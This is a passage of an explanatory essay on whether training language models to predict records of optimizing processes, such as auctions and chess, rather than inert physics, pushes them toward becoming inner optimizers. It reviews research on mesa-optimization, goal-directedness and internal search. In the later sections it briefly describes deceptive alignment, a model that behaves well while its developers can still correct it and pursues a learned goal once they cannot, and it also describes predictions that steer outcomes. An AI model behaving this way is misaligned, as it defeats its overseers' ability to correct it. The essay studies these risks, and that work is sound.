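# Does predicting the results of optimization, rather than of plain physics, push an AI toward optimizing internally?

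## Two kinds of record and three meanings of "inner optimizer"

A large language model is first trained to predict text. At every point in a large body of text, it assigns a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters so that the actual next word or fragment gets slightly more probability. Developers later train this model further on instructions and rewards.

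Training optimizes a model from the outside, by adjusting its parameters to improve a score. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training might also produce a model that optimizes internally, by searching among options for one that scores well. They called such a model a mesa-optimizer; "inner optimizer" means the same thing. They also briefly suggested that a model that has to predict people might become one, since people often act as optimizers. If so, the risk depends on what a text is about, and weather reports should be safer to learn from than auction results.

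Take one line of each.

> Harbour station, 14 March. Air temperature at noon: 11.4 °C
>
> Lot 212, oak writing desk. Closing price: £1,350

The people who wrote these lines only had to copy down a number. An observer read a thermometer, and a clerk wrote down the price when the hammer fell. Such lines are *observational text*, which reports something that happened in the world and that its author did not choose. A novel that gives the desk's price is not observational text, because the novelist can choose any price.

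A predictor that has read as far as the colon must estimate the number that follows. For the temperature, it can use the date, the place and any earlier readings on the page. For the price, it can use what oak desks usually sell for and any description of this one in the catalogue. Nobody chose the 11.4, but the £1,350 resulted from bidders each weighing paying a bit more against going home without a desk.

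### Scoring a prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI endangers humanity, give a medical example in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a web supplement to their book. A doctor's report describes a patient who becomes confused and develops tremors on the third day in hospital. A language model reads the report up to the result of the patient's blood ammonia test and predicts the next word. It gives "elevated" a probability of 70 percent, "normal" 20 percent, and all other words the remaining 10 percent. The actual word is "normal".

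The usual score for this is *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. Here it is −log₂(0.2), or about 2.32 bits. If the word had been "elevated", the loss would have been −log₂(0.7), or about 0.51 bits. If the model had given "normal" 40 percent, the loss would have been about 1.32 bits, exactly one bit less, because each doubling of the probability lowers the loss by one bit. If it had given "normal" zero probability, the loss would have been infinite, so a model should never rule out a word that might come.

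Training lowers the average loss over a vast number of words, and that average depends on how often the model is right across similar cases. Suppose that in cases like this one half the reports say "elevated" and half say "normal". The 70/20 forecast then loses 1.42 bits on average, and a 50/50 forecast loses 1 bit. The 0.42-bit difference is *recoverable loss*, error that a better model of the source would remove. Some of the remaining bit may be recoverable too, if something earlier in the report (a drug, an old diagnosis) helps distinguish the two kinds of patient. The loss that no model could remove is noise, and training gives no lasting advantage to a model that fits it.

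Yudkowsky and Soares use the example to argue that predicting a report can be harder than writing it. The doctor needed only the laboratory's result to write "normal", but the predictor needs to know some medicine. Yudkowsky had made the point more generally in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). One of the examples there is a list that gives the product of two primes and then the primes. Anyone can write "8633, 89, 97" by multiplying 89 by 97, but a model has to factor 8633 to predict the "89" that follows it. His less artificial examples are the results sections of scientific papers and news stories about what happened on a particular day, both of which are observational text.

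This much seems right, but one reader objected in a comment on the essay that its title is about what the models *are*, while its argument is only about the task they train on. The distinction matters here because a hard prediction task leaves room for a model to improve beyond what the writer could do, but the difficulty alone doesn't settle which kind of computation the model will use to improve. Factoring a large number plausibly calls for some sort of search, while forecasting the noon temperature, which is also hard, calls for physics. The same reader thought that by 2024 the question of what a model trained only to predict human text could do had become academic, since developers now add so much other training. Developers do add it, and it may well produce optimizers for reasons of its own, but it still starts from a model that learned by prediction.

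### Which processes optimize?

Here, a process is *optimizing* if it selects among options by how well they score, and *inert* if it does not. The weather the thermometer measures is inert. Bidding and competitive play are optimizing. Natural selection is too, even though nobody intends it, because variants that reproduce better persist and the rest disappear.

Researchers disagree about what optimizing is, and the line between the two kinds of record depends on the definition. Under Hubinger and colleagues' strict definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition concerns the algorithm the system runs, not how it behaves from outside. They give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but isn't an optimizer, because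 the search was done by the person who designed it.

They took the bottle cap from Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, whose post *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018) credits it in turn to Abram Demski. Filan was attacking a tempting definition, on which a system optimizes some quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. By that test the cap optimizes for water in the bottle. Worse, Filan's liver optimizes Filan's bank balance, since a person without a liver earns no money. In a follow-up, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan attacked the definition from the other side, with systems that do optimize and yet fail the test. (The name comes from thought experiments in moral philosophy in which a person chooses to do something that a hidden arrangement would have brought about anyway.)

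Filan wanted a definition that someone could apply by inspecting a system's workings, without running it. When reviewing the 2018 post later, Filan knew of no one who had produced one. In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, lists finding an exact definition among its core problems.

The ammonia reading in the hospital report depends partly on the patient's liver, which clears ammonia from the blood. Natural selection shaped the liver, but nothing in it was comparing options and keeping the best on the patient's third day in hospital, so the reading has an inert source in the sense above. The typical liver size of a species is different, because selection among many animals helped to set it. A record can therefore describe something that an optimizing process made without recording that process at work, and much text about machines, bodies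 and buildings does this.

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives a much broader definition. A whole physical system counts as optimizing if it tends to move from a wide range of starting points toward a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it ends up at the bottom wherever in the valley it starts, even if it is pushed halfway down. A growing tree also qualifies. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest, and neither does a satellite, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit. The bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because a water molecule that gets outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

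If we used Flint's definition to separate the two kinds of record, many records of ordinary physics would count as records of optimization. A cup of tea cools to room temperature however hot it starts, and continues to do so if someone warms it a little, so a log of its temperature would be a record of an optimizing system. Thermostats raise a different problem. Demski points out in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the definition of "optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization* covers processes that select among candidates but not processes that control something, as a thermostat does. Demski would rather not reserve the word for either.

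Flint also separates the ball from more interesting cases by asking how easily one could *retarget* the system. Changing a few memory cells in a robot carrying a vase can make it take the vase somewhere else, but no comparably small change will make the ball settle on the hillside. An auction is more like the robot, because raising one serious bidder's limit may well change the final price even though the bidding process stays the same.

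Yudkowsky's entry *Optimization*, last revised in May 2026, defines the term through prediction. It treats calling something an optimizer as a way of viewing it, which is useful when its results are easier to predict from a target than from its workings. Someone who plays chess against Magnus Carlsen can be confident that Carlsen will win without having any idea of his next move. A ball on a rugged mountain is the opposite case. Following the slope from point to point predicts which pit the ball gets stuck in, while supposing that it is looking for the fastest way down predicts this badly. This standard also matches intuition about the thermometer and the auction. Supposing that the air has a goal doesn't help forecast the noon temperature, but asking what the bidders want is a sensible way to start predicting the price.

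However, a record that gives only the result of an optimizing process may be much easier to predict than one that gives every step. In the chess example, you can predict that Carlsen will win without knowing how to play chess.

### Fitting, searching and having a goal

It is at least as unclear what it would mean for the *predictor* to be an optimizer, since researchers have used the term for three quite different things.

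The weakest is *internal fitting*: while making a prediction, the model fits parameters to the data in its context. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to predict the next item in sequences of numbers. A different randomly chosen system generated each sequence, so the model could not simply memorize one rule. In the simplest case each item is the previous one multiplied by some fixed Φ, and the best way to predict is to work out Φ from the items so far by minimizing the squared error

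$$L(\Phi) = \sum_{t} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t+1} - \Phi s_t \rVert^2 .$$

Say the context is 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25. Starting from Φ = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size 0.1 moves Φ to about 0.26, a second step moves it to about 0.39, and further steps approach 0.5, which gives the correct next item, 0.125. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a simplified attention layer can carry out such a step. They also found signs of a similar procedure in their trained models. Early layers copied each item next to its successor, creating the pairs needed for the fit, and later layers improved the fit.

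They called this mechanism a mesa-optimizer, and it arguably fits a literal reading of the 2019 definition. But it only improves the fit of a small model to some numbers, and those numbers came from simple dynamical systems that select nothing. So if internal fitting is enough to make an inner optimizer, training on an inert record can already produce one.

*Internal search* is a stronger meaning, in which the model predicts by comparing possible actions or plans. The plans may be someone else's. For example, a predictor could estimate the price of lot 212 by considering the bids each person in the room could make and working out which would suit that person best. The model would be searching with each bidder's objective, but only to predict the price accurately.

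In practice, it is hard to say where search stops. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* (2023) imagines a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on rules of thumb, many of which came from years of slower, more careful analysis. The post predicts that neural networks will similarly use messy heuristics that resemble parts of a search, and it treats optimization as a matter of degree. A *learned shortcut* is a rule or formula a model has picked up that gives an optimizer's result without searching for it. For example, a predictor with a good enough shortcut for auction prices would not need to consider any bids.

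The strongest sense is a *goal of its own*, where the model chooses its outputs for their effects. Suppose the auction house publishes the model's price estimates before each sale, and bidders pay attention to them. Some estimates will then tend to come true because the house published them. A model that picks its estimate for that reason is steering the sale. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes this incentive in a model that maximizes predictive accuracy, which does best by finding a prediction that makes itself both stable and likely. The paper does not assume that models will generally maximize accuracy. In ordinary training on stored text, the model has nothing to steer, because the clerk wrote down £1,350 before the model made its guess.

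Most of the worry in the safety literature is about models with goals of their own. Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, complained in *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019) that arguments about AI risk conflate running an optimization algorithm with optimizing the world. A program that finds the best value satisfying a set of linear equations and inequalities runs an optimization algorithm but doesn't push its surroundings toward any outcome. A simple reinforcement learner that looks up its actions in a table does push its surroundings toward an outcome but runs no internal search, so neither property implies the other. Skalse had seen no good argument that a powerful enough solver would start to optimize the world.

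One reply to Skalse granted that a solver won't usually turn itself into such a system, but pointed out that training can turn it into one by altering the model step by step. The reply also distinguished two dangers. The first is that a model that merely searches can search for the wrong thing, because any search has an objective. The second, *deceptive alignment*, also requires a model that picks its actions for their consequences well beyond the present task. Hubinger explained it in a 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, using the example of a model that learns to solve mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. The model learns to pursue the arrow rather than the exit. It also infers that it is in training, so it heads for the exit while its developers could still correct it and goes after arrows once they can't. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* also identifies long-term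 planning as the ability that most raises the risk.

So internal search is a concern mainly for what it might become or what it might be aimed at, and internal fitting by itself is hardly a concern. Although the 2019 paper defines optimizers in terms of search, a footnote says that the ultimate worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

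The original question therefore splits into three. First, do records of optimizing processes push a predictor toward inner optimization, and if so, is it toward fitting, toward search, or as far as having a goal? Second, do inert records lack that push? If a long run of weather data also pushes a predictor toward inner optimization, then sorting text by its source won't prevent it. Third, how much of the observational text that models learn from is of each kind?

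## Why records of optimizers are expected to produce inner optimizers

The idea that records of optimizers tend to produce inner optimizers goes back to a short passage on "human modeling" in the 2019 paper. Hubinger and colleagues reason that people often optimize, so a system that reasons about people will probably have to reason about optimization, and could then likely use the same machinery to optimize for itself. Predicting a person might require running something close to human judgment, "complete with internal motives for making one decision over another". They therefore expect tasks that don't benefit from modeling people to be less likely to produce inner optimizers. They add that a model of people may help wherever people generated the training data, even if the task never mentions them.

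The paper is mostly about reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues also posted this part of it on a forum, as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*. One reader commented that it hardly discussed models trained to predict, though these might also become inner optimizers if their data were diverse enough. Another reader extended the argument from people to any party that optimizes, which would include firms and trading programs. A later lecture text, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), describes mesa-optimization as possible whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including in next-word prediction.

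For lot 212, the oak desk, the argument runs as follows.

1. The outcome depends on which option scores best. The desk sells for £1,350 because at that price only one bidder still prefers the desk to the money.
2. Options and circumstances vary too much to memorize. No two sales have the same lots and the same people in the room.
3. The predictor therefore lowers its loss by working out each bidder's best option.
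4. Machinery that works out the best option for a bidder can also work out the best option for the model.

The first three steps of the argument lead to the conclusion that a predictor will search internally, but the fear that it will acquire a goal of its own depends on the fourth step.

### Predicting through goals

The claim that wants are the best guide to behavior is much older. In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) called this way of predicting behavior the *intentional stance*. You treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. In the *physical stance*, you instead predict from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics.

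The philosopher Robert Nozick had objected that clever enough beings would not need to think about wants. Martians who were good enough physicists, for example, could compute Wall Street particle by particle and know days ahead where the Dow Jones index would close. Dennett replied that they would still miss a pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians could predict each movement of the dialing finger and each vibration of the vocal cords, but they would not see that countless other movements, or a different broker, could have placed the same order with the same effect on the market.

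Dennett then has a Martian compete with a human at prediction. Both watch a woman answer the phone. From her side of the call, it seems the caller will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner. She asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that within an hour a car will pull up and two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating details such as how the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away.

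Like the human, a language model has no data on the particles involved in an event. It has only a few lines of text, so if considering what an agent wants helps anyone predict what will happen, it should help the model.

However, Dennett also concedes that the intentional stance is notoriously bad at predicting exactly what a stock trader will buy or sell. It does better with coarser predictions, such as that a certain trader won't buy utilities today. In chess, it often can't identify the exact move, but it can narrow the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen. If 36 moves are legal and the player always picks one of six sensible ones, spreading the probability evenly over those six instead of all 36 lowers the log loss by log₂(36/6), or about 2.6 bits per move. The gain is less obvious for a closing price. Bidders want every desk cheaply, so knowing this about lot 212 narrows its price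 very little. The predictor would need to know how much each bidder is willing to pay, which isn't in the catalogue.

Dennett uses a lectern as an example of an object whose behavior is no easier to predict if we attribute goals to it. If we suppose that the lectern wants to stay where it is, we correctly predict that it will stay there, but we could already predict that without the goal. So the test for attributing a goal to something is whether doing so improves on the predictions we could make without it.

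Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this test into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a system's behavior. Described as a *device*, the system is a rule that maps what it has sensed and done to what it does next. Described as an *agent*, it is a goal, plus the assumption that it usually takes an action that serves the goal best. Each explanation assigns a probability to the observed actions, $M_d$ for the device and $M_g$ for the agent. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

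$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

The negative logarithms of $M_d$ and $M_g$ are the total log losses of two predictors, only one of which uses goals, so comparing $M_d$ with $M_g$ favors the predictor with the lower loss.

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. The device predictor uses only the cell in front of the triangle and the triangle's last move, which gives 24 possible combinations. It learns what the triangle tends to do in each. The agent predictor considers four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal it computes the best moves from every cell, and it allows for some rate of mistakes. Converted into bits, the losses were:

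| Path of the triangle | Device predictor | Agent predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 26 | 54 |
| Straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| To a balloon by a roundabout route | 121 | 104 |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 93 | 44 |
| Random moves | 204 | 208 |

Assuming that the triangle had goals improved predictions even when it pursued them inefficiently. On the roundabout route, it took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, and the agent predictor still did better by about 17 bits. But the assumed goals have to be roughly right. The 44 bits for the path that changes direction come from a version that lets the triangle switch balloons. A version that assumed one fixed goal lost 133 bits, far more than the device predictor, which used no goals.

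This is decent evidence for the first step of the argument, at least in small grid worlds. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tried their method only in such worlds, and they also gave the agent predictor the list of possible goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether anyone can, even in principle, tell agents from non-agents by checking whether their behavior is optimal for some task. That matters less here, because treating the triangle as an agent can give a predictor lower loss whether or not the triangle really is one.

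More importantly, the agent predictor solves a planning problem for each balloon before it predicts anything, and the losses in the table don't count that computation. Orseau and colleagues ran into the same problem when they considered penalizing devices for computing time. The penalty wouldn't cover the agents' planning, so almost everything might look like an agent, and they suggested handicapping the agents to compensate.

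They also give the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as an example of agent-like behavior without search. The network picks strong moves even with the program's tree search turned off. It is easiest to describe as wanting to win, although it only maps positions to moves. If one network can play this way without search, another can presumably predict such play without search. A source that is easiest to describe by its goal therefore doesn't force the predictor to search.

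### When search beats stored rules

Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when search is worth learning. It measures optimization power in bits, which are different from the bits of log loss. Each bit halves the number of remaining candidates, so choosing the best of about a million options takes about 20 bits.

Training has a total of *P* bits to spend on *N* different situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. If training only stores rules, it has to divide its effort, and each situation gets *P*/*N*. Alternatively, it can spend *f*(*p*) bits on building a model that searches when it runs and contributes *p* bits of its own. The model can direct its whole search at whatever situation it is in, so each situation gets

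$$\frac{P - f(p)}{N} + p.$$

Say *P* is 1000, a search contributes 20 bits, and learning to search costs 400.

| Situations (*N*) | Stored rules only | With search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1000/10 = 100 | 600/10 + 20 = 80 |
| 20 | 1000/20 = 50 | 600/20 + 20 = 50 |
| 100 | 1000/100 = 10 | 600/100 + 20 = 26 |

Stored rules score higher with 10 situations, and search scores higher with 100. They break even at *f*/*p* situations, which here is 400/20 = 20. The amount of training, *P*, doesn't affect the break-even point as long as it is enough to learn the search, because more training raises both scores equally.

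Whether search beats stored rules for auctions depends on how you count the situations. *N* counts only those that need different policies, which may be far fewer than the 10,000 different lots an auction house might sell in a year. If the lots fall into 15 kinds, and one pricing rule works well enough for each kind, *N* is 15 and stored rules beat search by about 67 to 60. If the price depends mostly on who turns up and what they know, *N* could be in the thousands. Hubinger and colleagues admit in a footnote that *N* is somewhat vague because an environment can be divided into situations at several levels.

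The assumption that each task needs a completely different policy looks especially doubtful for language models. A reader of the forum version observed that GPT-2, an early language model, did very well on many tasks with a single way of predicting. When tasks share that much, adding more of them makes the shared part more valuable instead of leaving less training for each task.

Chess raises the same difficulty, because games soon reach positions that nobody has recorded, so a predictor can't memorize the moves. But predicting match results may take little more than a rating for each side. In tic-tac-toe, simple rules give perfect play, so Hubinger and colleagues use it as their example of a game where there is no reason to expect training to produce an optimizer.

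Another reader objected to the toy model's assumption that *f*, the difficulty of learning to search, is about the same however many situations there are. The model assumes this because optimization is a general procedure. The reader called the assumption blatantly false for any realistic optimizer, which has to build in knowledge of its subject to search efficiently. Some problems that are very hard in general become easy when they have a special structure and the solver uses it. The reply was that *f* does vary with the environment, but that environments differ more in how much optimization they need. The reader had the opposite intuition, and the exchange ended there.

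The reader seems right about auctions. Searching over bids requires knowing what each bidder is willing to pay, and learning to estimate that for furniture doesn't teach a model to estimate it for shares in a mining company. If the extra knowledge raises *f* from 400 to 800, the break-even point doubles to 40 situations. Another comment made the related point that search generalizes well only if the searcher can identify the options, predict what each would lead to, and judge how good that would be. In observational text, the predictor often has to guess all of these from a line or two.

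Experiments have found roughly the predicted crossover, but it is from memorizing to a more general way of predicting, not from stored rules to search. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) trained transformers on tasks such as drawing balls from urns and fitting straight-line relationships. As the training tasks became more diverse, the models went from behaving as if they had memorized the tasks to behaving as if they had learned a general method. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) predicts from theory that the crossover comes at about 40 tasks for one kind of fitting problem with 24-dimensional inputs, and in its experiments the change came between 24 and 48. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesizes that above some threshold of task diversity, a model learns the general method without ever memorizing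 the tasks.

These results support the idea that variety discourages memorizing. But they don't involve data from optimizers such as auctioneers or chess players, and *N* in the toy model doesn't depend on whether the source optimizes. Varied weather could raise *N* just as varied bidding could, so this part of the argument gives no reason to treat records of optimizers differently from records of plain physics.

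### Can stored rules go all the way?

Hubinger and colleagues thought a network would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play games like chess well. One reader disagreed and expected that a big enough network with enough training could play well using many heuristics.

Another reader invented a game to show that heuristics can't always be enough. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and after each turn a cryptographic function scrambles the result. After ten turns, the first bit of the scrambled string decides who wins. The scrambling leaves no useful pattern to learn, so playing well seems to require checking the 1,024 ways the game can go. The defender of heuristics accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but couldn't define "realistic".

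Heuristics have less trouble with the game if the task is to predict how people play it. People can't compute a cryptographic function in their heads, so without a computer their moves would be close to random, and finding the winning moves would barely improve the predictions. A predictor has to match the option that somebody chose, which may not be the best one. When bidders go by rules of thumb, learning those rules may predict the price better than working out what an ideal bidder would do. The push toward search should therefore be strongest when the people or systems being predicted optimize well, in ways that stored rules can't easily reproduce.

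### What search costs

Hubinger and colleagues' second argument for search is that it compresses complex behavior into a short program. A program that can find a way through any maze is shorter than the list of turns through one long maze. If training favors short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce the general maze-solver even from a single maze.

The forum essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, from August 2022, replies that a short program can take a very long time to run. Human programmers like short programs because their time is expensive and computer time is cheap. When training a neural network, running time is a tighter limit than program length. The essay gives the example of a network with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Training looks for the parameters that perform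 best within those limits, and any computation or memory used to compare candidates is unavailable for a better direct rule. The essay makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes, where there may be no method that needs less computation than search.

The 2019 paper already predicted that penalizing the length of a model's description would favor inner optimizers and that penalizing its running time would disfavor them. The disagreement is over which penalty better describes the training of real networks.

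John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the essay was attacking brute-force search. Wentworth uses "search" to mean a procedure that takes in any of a wide range of problems and returns a good solution, and that can use analogies and subproblems instead of checking candidates one by one. Such a procedure would need much less computation than brute-force search for what it can do, but it would also be much harder to distinguish from a collection of good heuristics. The essay's author replied that reasoning of this kind, which evaluates perhaps a few dozen possibilities, is not very search-like.

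Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) have since measured how many steps ahead models can search in a single pass through their layers. In *The Depth Ceiling*, they gave models a starting point with several branches of equal length, told them which endpoint to reach, and asked for the first step toward it. No local clue identifies the right branch, so the model has to trace the path internally. A small transformer trained from scratch learned to do this for paths that needed up to three steps of look-ahead. Two much larger models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, reached five steps after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, reached seven with examples in its prompt.

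These limits seem to come mainly from the difficulty of *finding* the procedure. Models trained on five-step problems went on to solve some eight-step ones, though training directly on eight-step problems taught them nothing. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't help. When Xu and colleagues let models write out the steps, the models learned to handle 20 steps after only 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small models learned at least 15 internal steps from a mixture of easy and hard problems. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer with *k* layers that can look ahead 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps, or 33 steps with eight layers. It also proves that gradient-based training can produce this transformer, given carefully chosen examples of written-out reasoning.

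Hubinger and colleagues call this property *reachability*. Training changes a network a little at a time, so an algorithm that would work very well may never appear if half of it is useless on its own. In the path-finding task half of it was useless, because only complete look-ahead helped. With auction records, a partial algorithm is probably more useful. A model that can detect only that two people badly want the desk can already move some probability to higher prices. Some sales are also much easier to predict than others, like the mixture of easy and hard problems. So a price predictor might learn search gradually, but it might equally learn a pricing rule along the way and then have little left to gain from search.

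### Adding up the pressure

The word "push" has covered several things so far. A mechanism may be very useful but only rarely, or useful only if the model has nothing better, or useful but too expensive. The *pressure* toward a mechanism combines these. It is how often the mechanism helps, times the bits of loss it saves when it does, minus what it costs the model in capacity and depth:

$$\text{pressure} = q\,b - c.$$

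Here *q* is the fraction of predictions that the mechanism improves. The saving *b* is the average number of bits of loss it removes from each of those predictions, compared with the best the model could do without it. The penalty *c* is the loss it adds per prediction by occupying parameters and layers that the model could have used for something else.

Suppose that one word in 100,000 of the training text is a closing price, and that searching over bids saves 2 bits on each one, or 0.00002 bits per word of text. If a simple pricing rule already saves 1.9 of those 2 bits, search saves only the remaining 0.1, or 0.000001 bits per word. A search procedure useful only for bids would then be worth learning only if it used almost none of the model's resources.

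The figures are invented, but they show where the argument is weakest and how its defenders could repair it. If the kind of general search procedure Wentworth describes helped with chess moves, negotiations and election campaigns as well as auction prices, the model would need only one copy of the shared part, and *q* would include all of these uses. The argument for a strong push toward search in a language model is therefore mostly an argument for general search, and it requires many subjects in which search could improve considerably on learned shortcuts.

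Even a positive pressure doesn't guarantee that training will find the mechanism. In the path-finding experiments, search would have greatly reduced the models' loss on eight-step problems, but direct training still didn't find it.

### Containing an optimizer and being one

Suppose a predictor does learn to search over bids. A reader commenting on the human-modeling passage objected that this would not make it an optimizer in the intended sense, because the model could use its optimizing machinery to predict what other agents will do or to plan for some objective of its own. The trained model would then be whatever decides how to use that machinery, so it would contain an optimizer rather than be one.

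The authors gave two answers. In one, they conceded that the passage runs two ideas together. A network might consult a model of human reasoning, or it might become a humanlike reasoner with humanlike goals, because that is a good way to approximate what such a reasoner produces. A network that became such a reasoner would be an optimizer in the full sense. But they were unsure how likely this is, expected it only for tasks close to something distinctly human, such as judging criminal cases or writing fiction, and called the argument "pretty speculative".

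This route looks even less promising for auction prices. At least two bidders who want opposite things set the price of lot 212. If a model took on one bidder's goal of getting the desk cheaply, and that goal affected its forecast, it would predict too low a price. To predict well, the model has to represent what each bidder wants without favoring any of them.

The other answer was that the whole system is learned, so nothing restricts its machinery to one purpose. A network could reuse what it learned for prediction to do optimization, or the reverse. The reader replied that this had never been in doubt, and that a learned policy could still contain an optimizer without being an optimizer itself.

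The definitions in the 2019 paper can support either answer to whether a predictor that searches over bids is a mesa-optimizer. The paper defines an optimizer by its internal search and applies the term "mesa-optimizer" to the whole network rather than to a subagent inside it, which would seem to include this predictor. But it also defines the *mesa-objective* as the criterion a mesa-optimizer uses to select among possible *outputs*, and the predictor's outputs are probabilities for the next word. The predictor uses a bidder's wish to pay less to help select among that bidder's possible bids. It then gives a high probability to whatever price seems likely to follow, however much the bidder would dislike it. Similarly, the human in Dennett's example can predict the bottle of wine without wanting any.

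A third reader doubted that machinery for reasoning about optimization can be reused to optimize, and replaced "optimization" with other words to show why. A system that can reason about photosynthesis can't use the same machinery to photosynthesize. Arithmetic is less clear, since reasoning about sums in the abstract may take different machinery from adding particular numbers. Optimization seems closer to arithmetic, because simulating a search for the best bid does find the best bid, whereas simulating a leaf makes no sugar. The doubt still applies when a model only reasons *about* optimizers, for instance by expecting the stronger chess player to win, because it then has no search to reuse.

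A predictor trained in the ordinary way on stored text also can't influence the text it predicts. So *b* is zero and *c* is at least zero for a goal of its own, and training puts no positive pressure on the predictor to develop one, however much of the text records optimizers.

The reuse becomes more plausible in later training, when developers reward a model for what its outputs achieve. In the toy model, if learning to predict has already used the 400 bits needed for search, later training can get its 20 bits without using any more, and search then beats stored rules for any number of situations. In practice, later training would still have to connect the search to a new objective, and the forum exchange doesn't settle how many bits that would take.

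## Why inert records might produce inner optimizers too

Four arguments suggest that a predictor could become an inner optimizer even if developers trained it only on inert records, such as rainfall tables and star catalogs. The arguments lead to different kinds of inner optimizer, and only the most speculative one supports the conclusion that inert text alone could produce a model with a goal of its own.

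### Physics that minimizes something

Physicists can state many laws as *extremal principles*, under which the outcome that occurs is the one that makes some quantity smallest (or occasionally largest). For example, light normally takes the fastest path between two points. Nothing in nature compares the paths, so the process is inert, but a model might have to compare them to predict where the light goes.

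Suppose a lamp hangs 1 meter above a pool, and a light sensor lies 1 meter below the surface and 1.628 meters to the side. Light takes 1.33 times as long to cross a meter of water as a meter of air. If it enters the water *x* meters to the side of the lamp, its travel time, in units of the time it needs to cross a meter of air, is

$$T(x) = \sqrt{1 + x^2} + 1.33\sqrt{1 + (1.628 - x)^2}.$$

| Entry point *x* (meters) | Travel time |
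|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.007 |
| 0.9 | 2.990 |
| 1.0 | 2.985 |
| 1.1 | 2.991 |
| 1.2 | 3.009 |

A predictor could try these entry points and keep the fastest. But it could also use Snell's law, which relates the angles of the light in air and in water, both measured from the vertical:

$$\sin\theta_{\text{air}} = 1.33\,\sin\theta_{\text{water}}.$$

Light that enters the water 1 meter to the side of the lamp arrives at 45°. The sine of its angle in the water is therefore 0.707/1.33, or 0.532, which makes the angle 32.1°. At that angle the light moves another 0.628 meters sideways while going down 1 meter, and hits the sensor. The two methods agree because the slope of *T* is sin θ(air) − 1.33 sin θ(water), which is zero at the minimum.

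So a predictor can use an extremal principle to optimize, but it doesn't have to. The computation it needs also depends on which numbers the record gives. If a lab notebook gives the angle in air, the predictor can calculate the angle in water with one line of arithmetic. If the notebook gives only the positions of the lamp and the sensor, the predictor still has to find the *x* that satisfies Snell's law, by messy algebra or trial and error. Even then, if the lab always hangs the lamp at the same height, a smooth curve through the earlier results would predict the new one almost as well.

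Objects that touch are harder to predict. When a crate lands on a heap of other crates, the force at each point of contact depends on the forces at the others, so a program can't calculate them one at a time. One approach uses the principle that contact forces dissipate energy as fast as possible. This turns the problem into a *convex* optimization, which a program can solve reliably because it can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. In 2021 Yaofeng Desmond Zhong, Biswadip Dey and Amit Chakraborty built such a solver into a neural network that predicts how touching objects move. The network therefore contains an optimizer, even though the objects it predicts don't select anything.

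However, its designers built the optimizer in. Their choice is some evidence that optimization can be worth the computation when predicting inert things, but it doesn't show that training would produce an optimizer. Contacts can also be simulated locally, without optimization, by treating each one as a very stiff spring and moving time forward in tiny steps. A language model has too few layers to take many tiny steps in one pass, and a written report of a warehouse accident seldom gives the position of every crate. A model that reads such reports would probably gain more from a few rules of thumb about falling crates than from an exact solver.

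### What AlphaFold learned

Protein structure is the best-studied case. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a low-energy shape. There are far too many possible shapes to try them all, and nobody knows a simple rule for predicting the shape from the chain.

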